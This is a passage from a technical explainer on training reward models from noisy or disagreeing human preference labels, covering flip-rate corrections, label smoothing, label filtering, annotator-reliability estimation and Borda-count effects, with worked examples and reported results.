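A single wrong label can cancel many correct ones. In the earlier example with two clips of the robot arm, the model scores clip A 3 points above clip B, so a label for A updates the model with a weight of 0.047, while a label for B updates it in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.953. If the label for B is a mistake, it cancels about twenty correct labels.

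A designer who knows how often labels are wrong can build that rate into the loss. This works when the errors are spread evenly, but real errors usually aren't. Newer methods therefore estimate how reliable each label is or leave out suspect labels.

### How flips distort the scores

Suppose annotators would choose A 95.3 percent of the time, so a lead of 3 is correct, but the recording process flips a fifth of their choices. If $p$ is the clean probability of choosing A and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, the share of labels that favour A is

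$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

In the example this is 77.2 percent, and a model trained on these labels learns a lead of 1.22 instead of 3. If the flip rate is uniform and below one half, the predicted preferences get weaker but keep their order.

Flipped labels shrink large score leads the most. With 20 percent of labels flipped, a lead of 1 becomes 0.57, a lead of 3 becomes 1.22 and a lead of 8 becomes 1.39. Agreement on any pair can't exceed 80 percent, so the labels for a clear lead and an overwhelming one look nearly the same. The labels also stop fitting the Bradley-Terry model. If A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, the flipped labels imply leads of 1.22 each, but a lead of only 1.38 for A over C. No set of scores can match all three, because the first two leads must add up to the third, so training produces scores that fit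 them only approximately.

Reward models can learn clear preferences from very noisy grades. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced increasing shares of the grades with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions stayed above 0.74 until every grade was random.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same formula with a separate flip rate for each comparison. A varying rate can reverse a ranking even when it stays below one half everywhere. Suppose annotators never compare two kettle answers with each other, only with the same third answer:

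| | Clean share preferring it to the third answer | Flip rate | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 40% | 58% |
| Answer B | 70% | 5% | 68% |

The reward model will rank B above A, and more labels of the same kind will only make it more certain.

In thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, errors can also be more common in one direction. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that this shifts the threshold at which a classifier calls an answer good. If 5 percent of deserved thumbs-up become thumbs-down and 20 percent of deserved thumbs-down become thumbs-up, an ideal classifier trained on the votes calls an answer good once 40 percent of its votes would be positive without errors. Giving each thumbs-down a weight of 0.575 and each thumbs-up a weight of 0.425 moves the threshold back to 50 percent.

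### Adding the flip rate to the prediction

One correction adjusts the model's prediction for label flips before comparing it with the label. The reward model still predicts the clean probability $p$, but the loss uses $\tilde p$, the probability that the label is A after possible flips. The loss is $-\log\tilde p$ when the label is A and $-\log(1-\tilde p)$ when it is B. Christiano and colleagues used this method, assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers are right by chance, so the assumed flip rate is 5 percent.

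With a lead of 3 and a flip rate of 20 percent, the loss is 0.26 for label A and 1.48 for label B, compared with 0.05 and 3.05 without the correction. The weights of the updates change to

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)}{\tilde p} = 0.035 \;\text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)}{1-\tilde p} = 0.119 \;\text{ for B}$$

A label for B now pulls 3.4 times as hard as a label for A, instead of 20 times. Labels for A are also 3.4 times as common, so the two pulls cancel and the lead stays at the correct value of 3. After training, the designer uses the scores without applying the flip rate.

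When the reward model scores one response 8 points above the other, the weight of a label favoring the lower-scored response falls to about 0.001. Most labeling mistakes therefore have little effect on a confident model, but correct labels are also slow to fix its confident mistakes.

### An unbiased loss and its price

The other classical correction leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss so that the effect of flips cancels on average. Natarajan and colleagues derive it for classifiers with two classes, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt it to comparisons. Let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the ordinary losses for labels A and B. The corrected losses $\tilde\ell_A$ and $\tilde\ell_B$ have to average to the ordinary loss for the clean label, whichever label that is:

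$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_A + \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_B = \ell_A, \qquad \varepsilon\,\tilde\ell_A + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\ell_B = \ell_B$$

Multiplying the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A - \varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and $\tilde\ell_B$ is the same with A and B exchanged. With a lead of 3, the ordinary losses are 0.049 and 3.049. If the clean label is A and the flip rate is 0.2, the corrected losses are:

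$$\text{correct label: } \frac{0.8\times0.049-0.2\times3.049}{0.6} = -0.951$$

$$\text{flipped label: } \frac{0.8\times3.049-0.2\times0.049}{0.6} = 4.049$$

Since 80 percent of the labels are correct, the average is $0.8\times(-0.951)+0.2\times4.049 = 0.049$, which is exactly the clean loss.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\ell_B-\ell_A$ equals A's lead, so the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus $\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ times the recorded winner's lead. Here that fraction is one third, and the correction lowers the loss by 1 when the label is correct, which makes it negative, and raises it by 1 when the label is flipped.

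The bonus has no upper limit, so when each pair has only one label, a large network that memorises the labels can keep lowering its loss by pushing the two scores in each pair further apart, even when the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that the parameters stay within a fixed range.

The main price is variance. The average in this table is always 0.049, but individual losses lie further and further from it:

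| Flip rate | Loss for a correct label | Loss for a flipped label | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.33 | 3.42 | 1.1 |
| 0.20 | −0.95 | 4.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.40 | −5.95 | 9.05 | 7.3 |
| 0.49 | −73.45 | 76.55 | 75.0 |

The formula divides by zero at a flip rate of one half, since the labels then contain no information. Chowdhury and colleagues note that multiplying the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps its variance bounded without changing the best policy, but this shrinks the useful signal by the same factor. They prove that training a policy with this loss takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as training on clean labels, which matches the factor for detecting a majority. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* predicts that noisy labels lead to the same scaling trend as perfect ones, but only with more comparisons.

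Chowdhury and colleagues tested the unbiased loss on film reviews, with an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40 percent of the training comparisons, trained a reward model and then trained a policy on its scores. The policy's average true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. The test suited the method because the flip rate was known and uniform, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards.

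### Label smoothing

A widely used alternative, label smoothing, gives every comparison the same soft label, slightly below certainty. If the label is A, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log p - \varepsilon\log(1-p)$$

Label smoothing looks much like the two corrections. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is never smaller than the loss with the flip rate in the prediction, so lowering the smoothed loss also limits the other. But different scores minimise the two losses. Smoothing also adds a term that the unbiased loss subtracts, so that term penalises the recorded winner's lead instead of rewarding it.

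The table compares the four losses for a lead of 3 and 20 percent flips. A positive weight increases A's lead and a negative weight reduces it. The last column gives the lead at which training settles if annotators would choose A 95.3 percent of the time:

| Loss | Weight of label A | Weight of label B | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.047 | −0.953 | 1.22 |
| Flip rate in the prediction | 0.035 | −0.119 | 3 |
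| Unbiased | 0.381 | −1.286 | 3 |
| Label smoothing | −0.153 | −0.753 | 0.68 |

Smoothing in effect flips the labels a second time. The flips have already reduced the share of labels favouring A from 95.3 to 77.2 percent, and smoothing lowers the target further, to 66.3 percent, rather than recovering the clean preference. It can still limit overconfidence when each pair has one label, because the ordinary loss would then keep pushing the scores apart, while smoothing at this rate stops doing so once the lead reaches 1.39.

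The results for smoothing are mixed. In the film-review test, smoothing raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87 when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.83 when they trained the policy directly with DPO.

Chatbots trained directly on comparisons also did better with the unbiased loss than with smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 10 percent and measured how often a chatbot's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. The unbiased loss improved the starting model's win rate by 51 percent, ordinary DPO by 46 percent and smoothing by 39 percent. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels, a chatbot trained with the unbiased loss beat reference answers to helpfulness prompts 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for ordinary DPO and 57 percent for smoothing.

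The advantage almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models on three datasets and averaged their accuracy over five tests. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the unbiased loss and smoothing both reached about 70 percent, compared with 68 percent for ordinary training. With 40 percent flipped, both fell to about 62 percent, slightly below ordinary training. The unbiased loss may have done poorly at 40 percent because of high variance, and errors already in the data may have contributed.

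Designers also have to estimate the flip rate. Natarajan and colleagues try several values and choose the one that works best on held-out data. Uniform flips in the held-out labels lower every model's accuracy but don't change which model is best. Still, the same 77.2 percent majority could come from a score lead of 3 with 20 percent flips or a lead of 1.22 with none. If a designer assumes 20 percent flips and a kind of pair gets 85 percent agreement, the implied clean probability is above 1, and training pushes the scores apart without limit. Pairs with an obvious answer can help designers estimate the rate, since disagreement about them probably reflects errors.

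### Estimating a flip rate for each label

Letting the flip rate vary makes the problem harder, because the formula for $\tilde p$ gives the same result if both $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are replaced by $1-p$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Suppose 68 percent of labels favour tables over plain text. This could mean that 80 percent of annotators prefer tables and 20 percent of the labels are wrong, or that 80 percent prefer plain text and 80 percent of the labels are wrong. The labels fit both explanations equally well, so a method needs other information to choose between them.

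CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, gets this information from a small set of trusted labels. It works with thumbs-style labels on single answers:

1. Set aside some answers with clean labels. In the experiments these were 5 percent of the training data.
2. Train a network to estimate two flip rates for each remaining answer: $\mu$, the chance that a deserved thumbs-up becomes a thumbs-down, and $\nu$, the chance of the opposite error.
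3. Use these rates to convert each recorded label $r$, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the clean label, $(r-\nu)/(1-\mu-\nu)$.
4. Compare the estimates with the clean labels by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match two collections. Matching two items costs more if their texts differ or their labels differ. Adjust the network to lower the total cost.
5. Train the reward model with the unbiased loss and the estimated rates.

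With $\mu=0.05$ and $\nu=0.2$, a thumbs-up becomes 1.07 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.27. No real vote can have these values, but the converted votes are correct on average. In the earlier example, these flip rates reduced the positive share from 90 percent to 87.5 percent. The converted votes average $0.875\times1.07-0.125\times0.27 \approx 0.9$, which recovers the original share.

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets with simulated flips whose rate varied between answers. The table shows how much of the variation in the original labels each method explained. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

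| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Unbiased loss, one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Individual rates, added to the prediction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the strongest existing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the individual rates with one shared rate worsened results more than replacing the unbiased loss, so most of the benefit came from the individual rates. A policy trained on scores from CleanRM's reward model was also safer, reaching 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef and 0.665 for ordinary training. However, some competing methods had a lower average absolute error on every dataset, so CleanRM's advantage depends partly on measuring squared error.

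The method needs clean labels for each kind of answer that has different labeling errors. If the trusted set contains no tables, it helps little with errors about tables. Pan and colleagues also say that clean labels may be expensive in some fields and that the method doesn't yet handle comparisons. In the experiments, the "clean" labels were those in the original dataset, which could themselves be wrong.

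Xu and colleagues avoid the need for trusted labels by assuming that errors follow a few measurable properties of a pair. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, works as follows:

1. Measure the average length of the two answers, how likely the language model finds them and how highly it scores them, along with the difference between the two answers on each measure.
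2. Predict each pair's flip rate from these features with logistic regression.
3. Train the policy briefly, then use its predictions to train the flip model. The idea is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.
4. Alternate between training the policy and the flip model, with each pair's flip rate added to the predicted preference.

A label with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the update favors the response that the label rejected. For example, suppose the label is B, the model gives A a lead of 3, and the estimated flip rate is 0.8. The update then increases A's lead with a weight of 0.035, the same as if the label had been A with a flip rate of 0.2.

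Xu and colleagues created flips with a fixed rule based on the same kinds of features, though they let the flip model see only the length features. These are the accuracies of a small language model on UltraFeedback, in percent:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 |
| Unbiased loss, one flip rate | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
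| Flipping-Aware DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The unbiased loss did worse than guessing when 40 percent of labels were flipped, which shows the risk of assuming that every label is equally likely to be flipped. The new method was about as accurate with 40 percent of labels flipped as with 20 percent, presumably because the flips followed a rule it could learn. Errors from an annotator who gets distracted at unpredictable moments would not follow such a rule.

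The gains were smaller when an AI judge compared the policies' answers with those of the starting model. With no added flips, Flipping-Aware DPO won 66.9 percent of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 67.0 percent. With 40 percent of labels flipped, they won 69.8 and 64.4 percent. On HH_Golden, a dataset where the two answers usually differ a lot, flips instead reduced ordinary DPO's win rate more than its accuracy. Flipping only 10 percent of labels lowered its accuracy from 98.9 to 93.5 percent and its win rate from 87 to 34 percent. Flipping-Aware DPO still won 89 percent.

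The brief initial training matters because the flip model and the policy depend on each other. On HH_Golden with 20 percent of labels flipped, accuracy was 97 to 99 percent with this training and 77 to 85 percent without it. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly if the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly, but the method is meant to produce such a policy. If the policy learns a common error early, the flip model may treat the correct labels as flipped, and training will then reverse them.

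### Leaving out suspect labels

Some methods exclude suspect labels instead of estimating how often each is wrong. SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, decides which labels to exclude by comparing them with the model's scores for similar answers:

1. Turn every answer into a list of numbers with a fixed language model, so that similar answers have similar lists.
2. Score the answers with the current reward model.
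3. Calculate the cost of matching each recorded label to each predicted score. The cost is high if the answers differ or if the label and score disagree.
4. Find the cheapest matching that covers only a chosen share of the data, and leave the rest unmatched. Researchers call this partial transport.
5. Update the reward model on the matched labels, then repeat.

Suppose twenty similar answers about kettles have a thumbs-up, one has a thumbs-down, and the reward model scores them all highly. The method leaves out the thumbs-down because it has no close match. The best share of labels to keep was roughly one minus the flip rate, so a designer would keep about 80 percent of the labels if 20 percent were flipped.

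In SelectiveRM's own tests with simulated label flips, it explained 30.8, 46.1 and 77.2 percent of the variation in the three datasets that CleanRM later used, compared with 8.7, 39.5 and 64.2 percent for ordinary training. On HelpSteer, a version that had to match every label reached 25.9 percent, so leaving labels out contributed to the gain. The effect on policies was modest, with one chatbot's HarmBench safety score rising from 0.727 to 0.745. When Pan and colleagues later compared SelectiveRM with CleanRM under the same conditions, CleanRM explained 2.5 to 5.7 percentage points more, but it also had the trusted labels.

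SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree with the labels of similar answers more often than wrong labels do. Like Cleanlab, it therefore misses errors that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the labels it selects, so the guarantee doesn't limit the model's errors on the kinds of answers that SelectiveRM excludes. Calculating the matching also takes more computation than ordinary training.

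In Collaborative Reward Modeling, Zhang and colleagues filtered comparisons by how well a reward model predicted them. They first trained a model on HH-RLHF several times and tracked the loss of each pair. Most pairs had a low, steady loss, some had a high loss, and others had a loss that fluctuated. Reward models trained only on the half with the steadiest low losses led to better policies than models trained on all the data.

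A model that filters its own training data can become trapped in its mistakes, since it discards the labels that would correct them. The method therefore trains two reward models together:

1. Order the comparisons from easy to hard, so that both models learn the clearer preferences first.
2. In each batch, have each model select the comparisons whose labels it finds most probable. By default, the share it keeps is one minus the expected flip rate.
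3. Train each model on the comparisons that the other selected.

On the five tests that Zhang and colleagues used for the other losses, the collaborative method averaged 76.9 percent with no added flips, 74.2 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped and 68.2 percent with 40 percent flipped. Ordinary training averaged about 72.5, 68 and 63 percent. The collaborative method did worse without the second model or without the ordering. Its gain with no added flips may come from removing errors already in the data, though the ordering itself could also have helped.

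The method requires training two models and having a rough estimate of the flip rate, although keeping 70 to 90 percent of the data worked well in most cases. Zhang and colleagues mainly tested 3-billion-parameter models on labels flipped uniformly at random. These are the easiest errors for two models to detect, because neither can learn a pattern in them. If both models learn the same bias from their shared data, neither will detect the other's mistakes.

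### When a correct label looks wrong

Filters based on surprise share a serious weakness: a correct judgement about an unusual case can look just like a mistake. Suppose 10,000 comparisons concern kettles, and annotators usually prefer the answer that recommends vinegar. In 100 of the comparisons, however, the kettle is made of a metal that acid could damage, so the answer that warns against vinegar is better. Ten percent of all labels are wrong at random, and the reward model has so far learned only the usual rule:

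| | Agrees with the usual rule | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kettles, 9,900 labels | 8,910 correct | 990 wrong |
| Unusual kettles, 100 labels | 10 wrong | 90 correct |

A filter that discards the 1,000 most surprising labels must choose them from the 1,080 in the right-hand column. On average, it deletes 83 of the 90 correct labels about unusual kettles and keeps all 10 wrong ones. The labels for these kettles favoured the warning by 90 to 10 before filtering, but afterwards they oppose it by about 10 to 7. With ordinary training, the model could have learned the exception from the original labels, but it learns the wrong rule from the filtered ones.

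Collaborative Reward Modeling is the most exposed to this problem, because the correct labels for the exception contradict both models' predictions until the models learn it. SelectiveRM could keep these labels if its language model places the unusual kettles close together and the reward model has started to score them correctly. Adding the flip rate to the prediction keeps every label but gives those that contradict the model less weight as it becomes more confident. Flipping-Aware DPO could even reverse the correct labels if they share features with common errors. The unbiased loss doesn't favour labels that fit the model, and CleanRM can recognise the exception if its trusted labels include some unusual kettles.

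In real preference data, too, some of the most suspicious labels are correct. Wang and colleagues sorted comparisons from HH-RLHF by the average score difference from their ten reward models and checked the labels against GPT-4. Among the 500 labels that the reward models' scores contradicted most strongly, 16.4 percent matched GPT-4's judgment. If GPT-4 is right, reversing all 500 would correct 418 labels and make 82 wrong. This check is less reliable for unusual preferences, though, because GPT-4 may favor the same kinds of typical answers as the reward models.

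Keeping only the easiest labels doesn't work best. When Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different tenths of the data, the model trained on the tenth with the strongest predicted preferences was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly while its loss on new comparisons rose, which suggests overfitting. But the two tenths whose labels looked most likely to be wrong produced models that did worse than guessing, so leaving all labels untouched also does harm.

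In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filter comparisons by the size of the score difference and ignore whether it agrees with the label. They reason that a single label is a poor estimate of a close preference. They calculate that estimating a choice probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, would take 81 to 97 labels per pair. In a sample of 512 comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83 percent of the time in the fifth with the largest score differences, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

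Lin and colleagues report that this filter improves both reward models and policies. It would keep the correct labels about unusual kettles, because the model's scores contradict them by a large margin. It also keeps confident errors for the same reason. It removes pairs with close scores, which also removes the evidence that some answers are about equally good.

A designer can use surprise to choose which labels to check, though surprise alone can't distinguish an error from an exception. In the kettle example, people would recheck 1,080 labels instead of 10,000. If they judged all of them correctly, they would fix the 990 wrong labels and keep the 90 correct ones. The 10 wrong labels that agree with the usual rule would remain, so they also need to check a random sample of unsurprising labels.

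## Combining annotators who disagree

Rechecking a doubtful label often means asking more people, who may disagree. If five annotators split three to two over which of two answers is better, the designer has to turn their votes into one training target. The right target depends on why they disagree. If the two in the minority made a mistake, the target should follow the majority. But if they simply prefer shorter answers, they haven't made a mistake for the majority to correct.

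### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to use the answer that most annotators chose. This works well against independent mistakes, but it discards how close the vote was. As Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, votes of 3 to 2 and 5 to 0 produce the same label. A soft label equal to each answer's share of the votes preserves the difference.

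Aggregating ratings loses information about disagreement, which affects the reward model's scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained a regression model on aggregated five-point ratings from HelpSteer2. Its scores for two answers to the same prompt differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 when some strongly preferred one and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained on these scores gets nearly as much reward for taking a side on a divisive question as for getting an uncontroversial one right.

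Majority labels don't always make a reward model less accurate, though. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on majority labels and on soft labels separately. With data from MultiPref, in which four people judge each pair, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9 percent with majority labels and 71.7 percent with soft labels. With HelpSteer3, soft labels did better, by 79.4 to 77.7 percent.

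Majority vote also gives every annotator equal weight. Suppose Ana is right 95 percent of the time, while Ben and Cara guess at random. Their majority is right only 72.5 percent of the time, so using Ana's labels alone would be more accurate.

### Estimating who is reliable

To give Ana more weight, the designer needs to know how often each person is wrong, which seems to require the true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979) solved this problem for patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method, expectation-maximisation (EM), estimates the true answers and the error rates in turn:

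1. Guess the true labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's reliability as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Use these reliabilities to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing, counting each uncertain label in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the current estimates are that Ana is right 90 percent of the time and Ben and Cara 60 percent. Ana votes for A, the other two vote for B, and both answers are equally likely to be better beforehand. Step 3 then gives

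$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.6\times0.6} = 0.8$$

Ana's label outweighs the other two. When the method returns to step 2, this pair adds 0.8 of a correct label to Ana's record and 0.2 to each of Ben's and Cara's.

The full version replaces the single reliability number with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a person gives each label for each true answer. If Ben labels many clear preferences as ties, his matrix will show it, and his ties will count as weak evidence.

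Each round fits the votes at least as well as the previous one, but the method can settle on a poor solution. As with flip rates estimated for each label, reversing every true label and treating people who are usually right as usually wrong fits the votes equally well. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most people are right.

Dawid and Skene's approach needs several labels for the same item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, linked different pairs through Bradley-Terry scores, so that annotators can be compared even if they judged different pairs. In their model, Crowd-BT, annotator $k$ has reliability $\eta_k$ and chooses A with probability

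$$\eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Crowd-BT uses the earlier method of including the flip rate in the prediction, but gives each annotator a separate rate. It therefore ignores votes from annotators who guess and reverses votes from those who are usually wrong. Training alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the flip rates.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who judged 400 pairs, with ten votes per pair. They started Crowd-BT either by assuming that everyone was perfect or by testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method put in the right order:

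| Average reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone assumed perfect | Crowd-BT, five test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| 0.67 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.50 | 54.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| 0.33 | 17.1 | 10.9 | 89.7 |

Pooled votes are almost useless when annotators' average reliability is 0.5, but Crowd-BT still did well because it relied on the good annotators and reversed the bad annotators' votes. When most annotators were usually wrong, it produced the reversed solution unless it had the test pairs.

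The gain was smaller with real people. In a task with known answers, 624 annotators made 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read. Bradley-Terry reached 67.0 percent accuracy when fitted to the majority vote for each pair and 68.0 percent when fitted to all votes, while Crowd-BT reached 69.6 percent. These annotators were fairly careful, so there were fewer errors to correct.

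### Reliability weights for language models

Two methods from 2026 conferences apply these ideas to chatbots. Both train the policy directly with DPO or similar losses, so their results don't show how accurate a separate reward model would be.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) present one of them in *RE-PO*. The policy's own probabilities supply a prediction $p$ that the recorded label is the clean preference. With the annotator's reliability $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct becomes

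$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Suppose the policy gives A a lead of 3 and an annotator with an estimated reliability of 0.9 chooses B. Then $p$ is 0.047, and the loss gives B a weight of $w = 0.31$ and A a weight of 0.69. The annotator's estimated reliability also moves slightly towards 0.31. Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly. If the policy instead starts with a bias that some annotators share, the estimates could fall for annotators who don't share it.

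The datasets in RE-PO's main experiments don't identify annotators, so the method estimates one reliability for all the labels rather than combining annotators. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, with a correction for length. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised the win rate from 28.5 to 35.5 percent for Mistral and from 40.8 to 44.1 percent for Llama. The Mistral result depends on the starting reliability, which was 0.9. With 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was about 31 percent. Label smoothing beat RE-PO in some cases, including one Llama comparison where the win rates were 48.1 and 46.9 percent.

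MultiPref does identify its 227 annotators. On this dataset, RE-PO raised Mistral's win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 percent and Llama's from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. But Cao and colleagues compared it only with ordinary DPO here. They didn't test a version that uses one reliability estimate for all annotators, so the gain may not come from estimating each annotator's reliability separately.

Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), estimates the labels before training the policy:

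1. Fit a confusion matrix for each annotator with EM, using three possible true answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie.
2. Drop the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie, and use the most probable winner for the rest.
3. Weight each remaining pair in the DPO loss by how strongly the reliable annotators agreed.

If all annotators are equally reliable, a 5 to 0 vote has a weight of 0.88 and a 3 to 2 vote has a weight of 0.51. The weight never falls below 0.5, so close votes still have considerable influence unless step 2 removes them, as it often does. On MultiPref, 29 percent of pairs became ties, compared with 12 percent when every vote counted equally.

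RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 percent with Llama and MultiPref. It reached 35.8 percent without the reliability estimates and 37.5 percent without the weights, so most of the benefit came from re-estimating the labels. Dropping the pairs annotators said they were least sure about gave only 36.1 percent.

RGPO also raised the win rate on HelpSteer2, from 28.8 to 31.8 percent, although this dataset has no annotator identities. The researchers instead treated all ratings in the same list position as if they came from one person. That makes it less clear that RGPO works by finding reliable people, and it may help partly by removing contested pairs. Even with real identities, the reliability estimates are poor for people who gave few labels, and most of the lowest scores on MultiPref belonged to such people.

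### When nobody is wrong

All these methods assume that each pair has one true answer. Suppose 70 percent of annotators always prefer detailed answers, 30 percent always prefer short ones, and every pair contains one detailed answer and one short one. Crowd-BT can fit these votes perfectly by giving the minority a reliability of zero, which makes it count every vote for a short answer as a vote for the detailed one.

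Differences in taste are common in real data. Zhang and colleagues found substantial disagreement about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They could not ask the annotators, so the causes are their own interpretation. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether 53 or 356 words was the better length for advice on buying a gold or silver necklace. Factual or other errors in the answers played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases.

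Even if everyone answers honestly and without error, the pooled result can be surprising. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. These are the shares of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column:

| | over A | over B | over C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
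| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Sixty percent of people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C. But if annotators see all three pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. It scores B 0.3 higher than A, which predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A.

The reason lies in the loss. Training reaches its minimum when the predicted wins of each answer match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a \succ b)$$

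A Bradley-Terry reward model always predicts more wins for an answer with a higher score, so the answer with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training produces this ranking whenever annotators compare all pairs equally often and their choices depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging.

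B is a defensible winner because nobody ranks it last. But if the data left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would win. The answer that the reward model scores highest can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best pretend to rank B last, the average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins.

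The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of these users and raises it by 10 points for each of the 20 percent who need it. The average benefit is then 1.2 points, yet 80 percent of comparisons go against mentioning the grant. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Fitting ratings by squared error would recover it, but only if everyone's ratings measured benefit on the same scale. Bradley-Terry also recovers this ranking if disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer, because no answer then matters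 unusually much to a few people.

### Predicting a spread of opinions

If a single score hides disagreement, the reward model can predict a range of scores instead. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model, each answer has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the scores that different people would give follow a normal distribution. The probability that someone prefers A is

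$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version gives each answer a probability for every level on a fixed scale of scores, so it can also represent two separate camps.

The researchers tested both models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, half of which reward helpfulness and half harmlessness. The models' input didn't include which standard applied. Their output can be used to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than unseen influences. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 89 percent when trained only on the helpfulness data, 77 percent on the harmlessness data and 53 percent on both together. The drop on the combined data showed that it contained conflicting standards.

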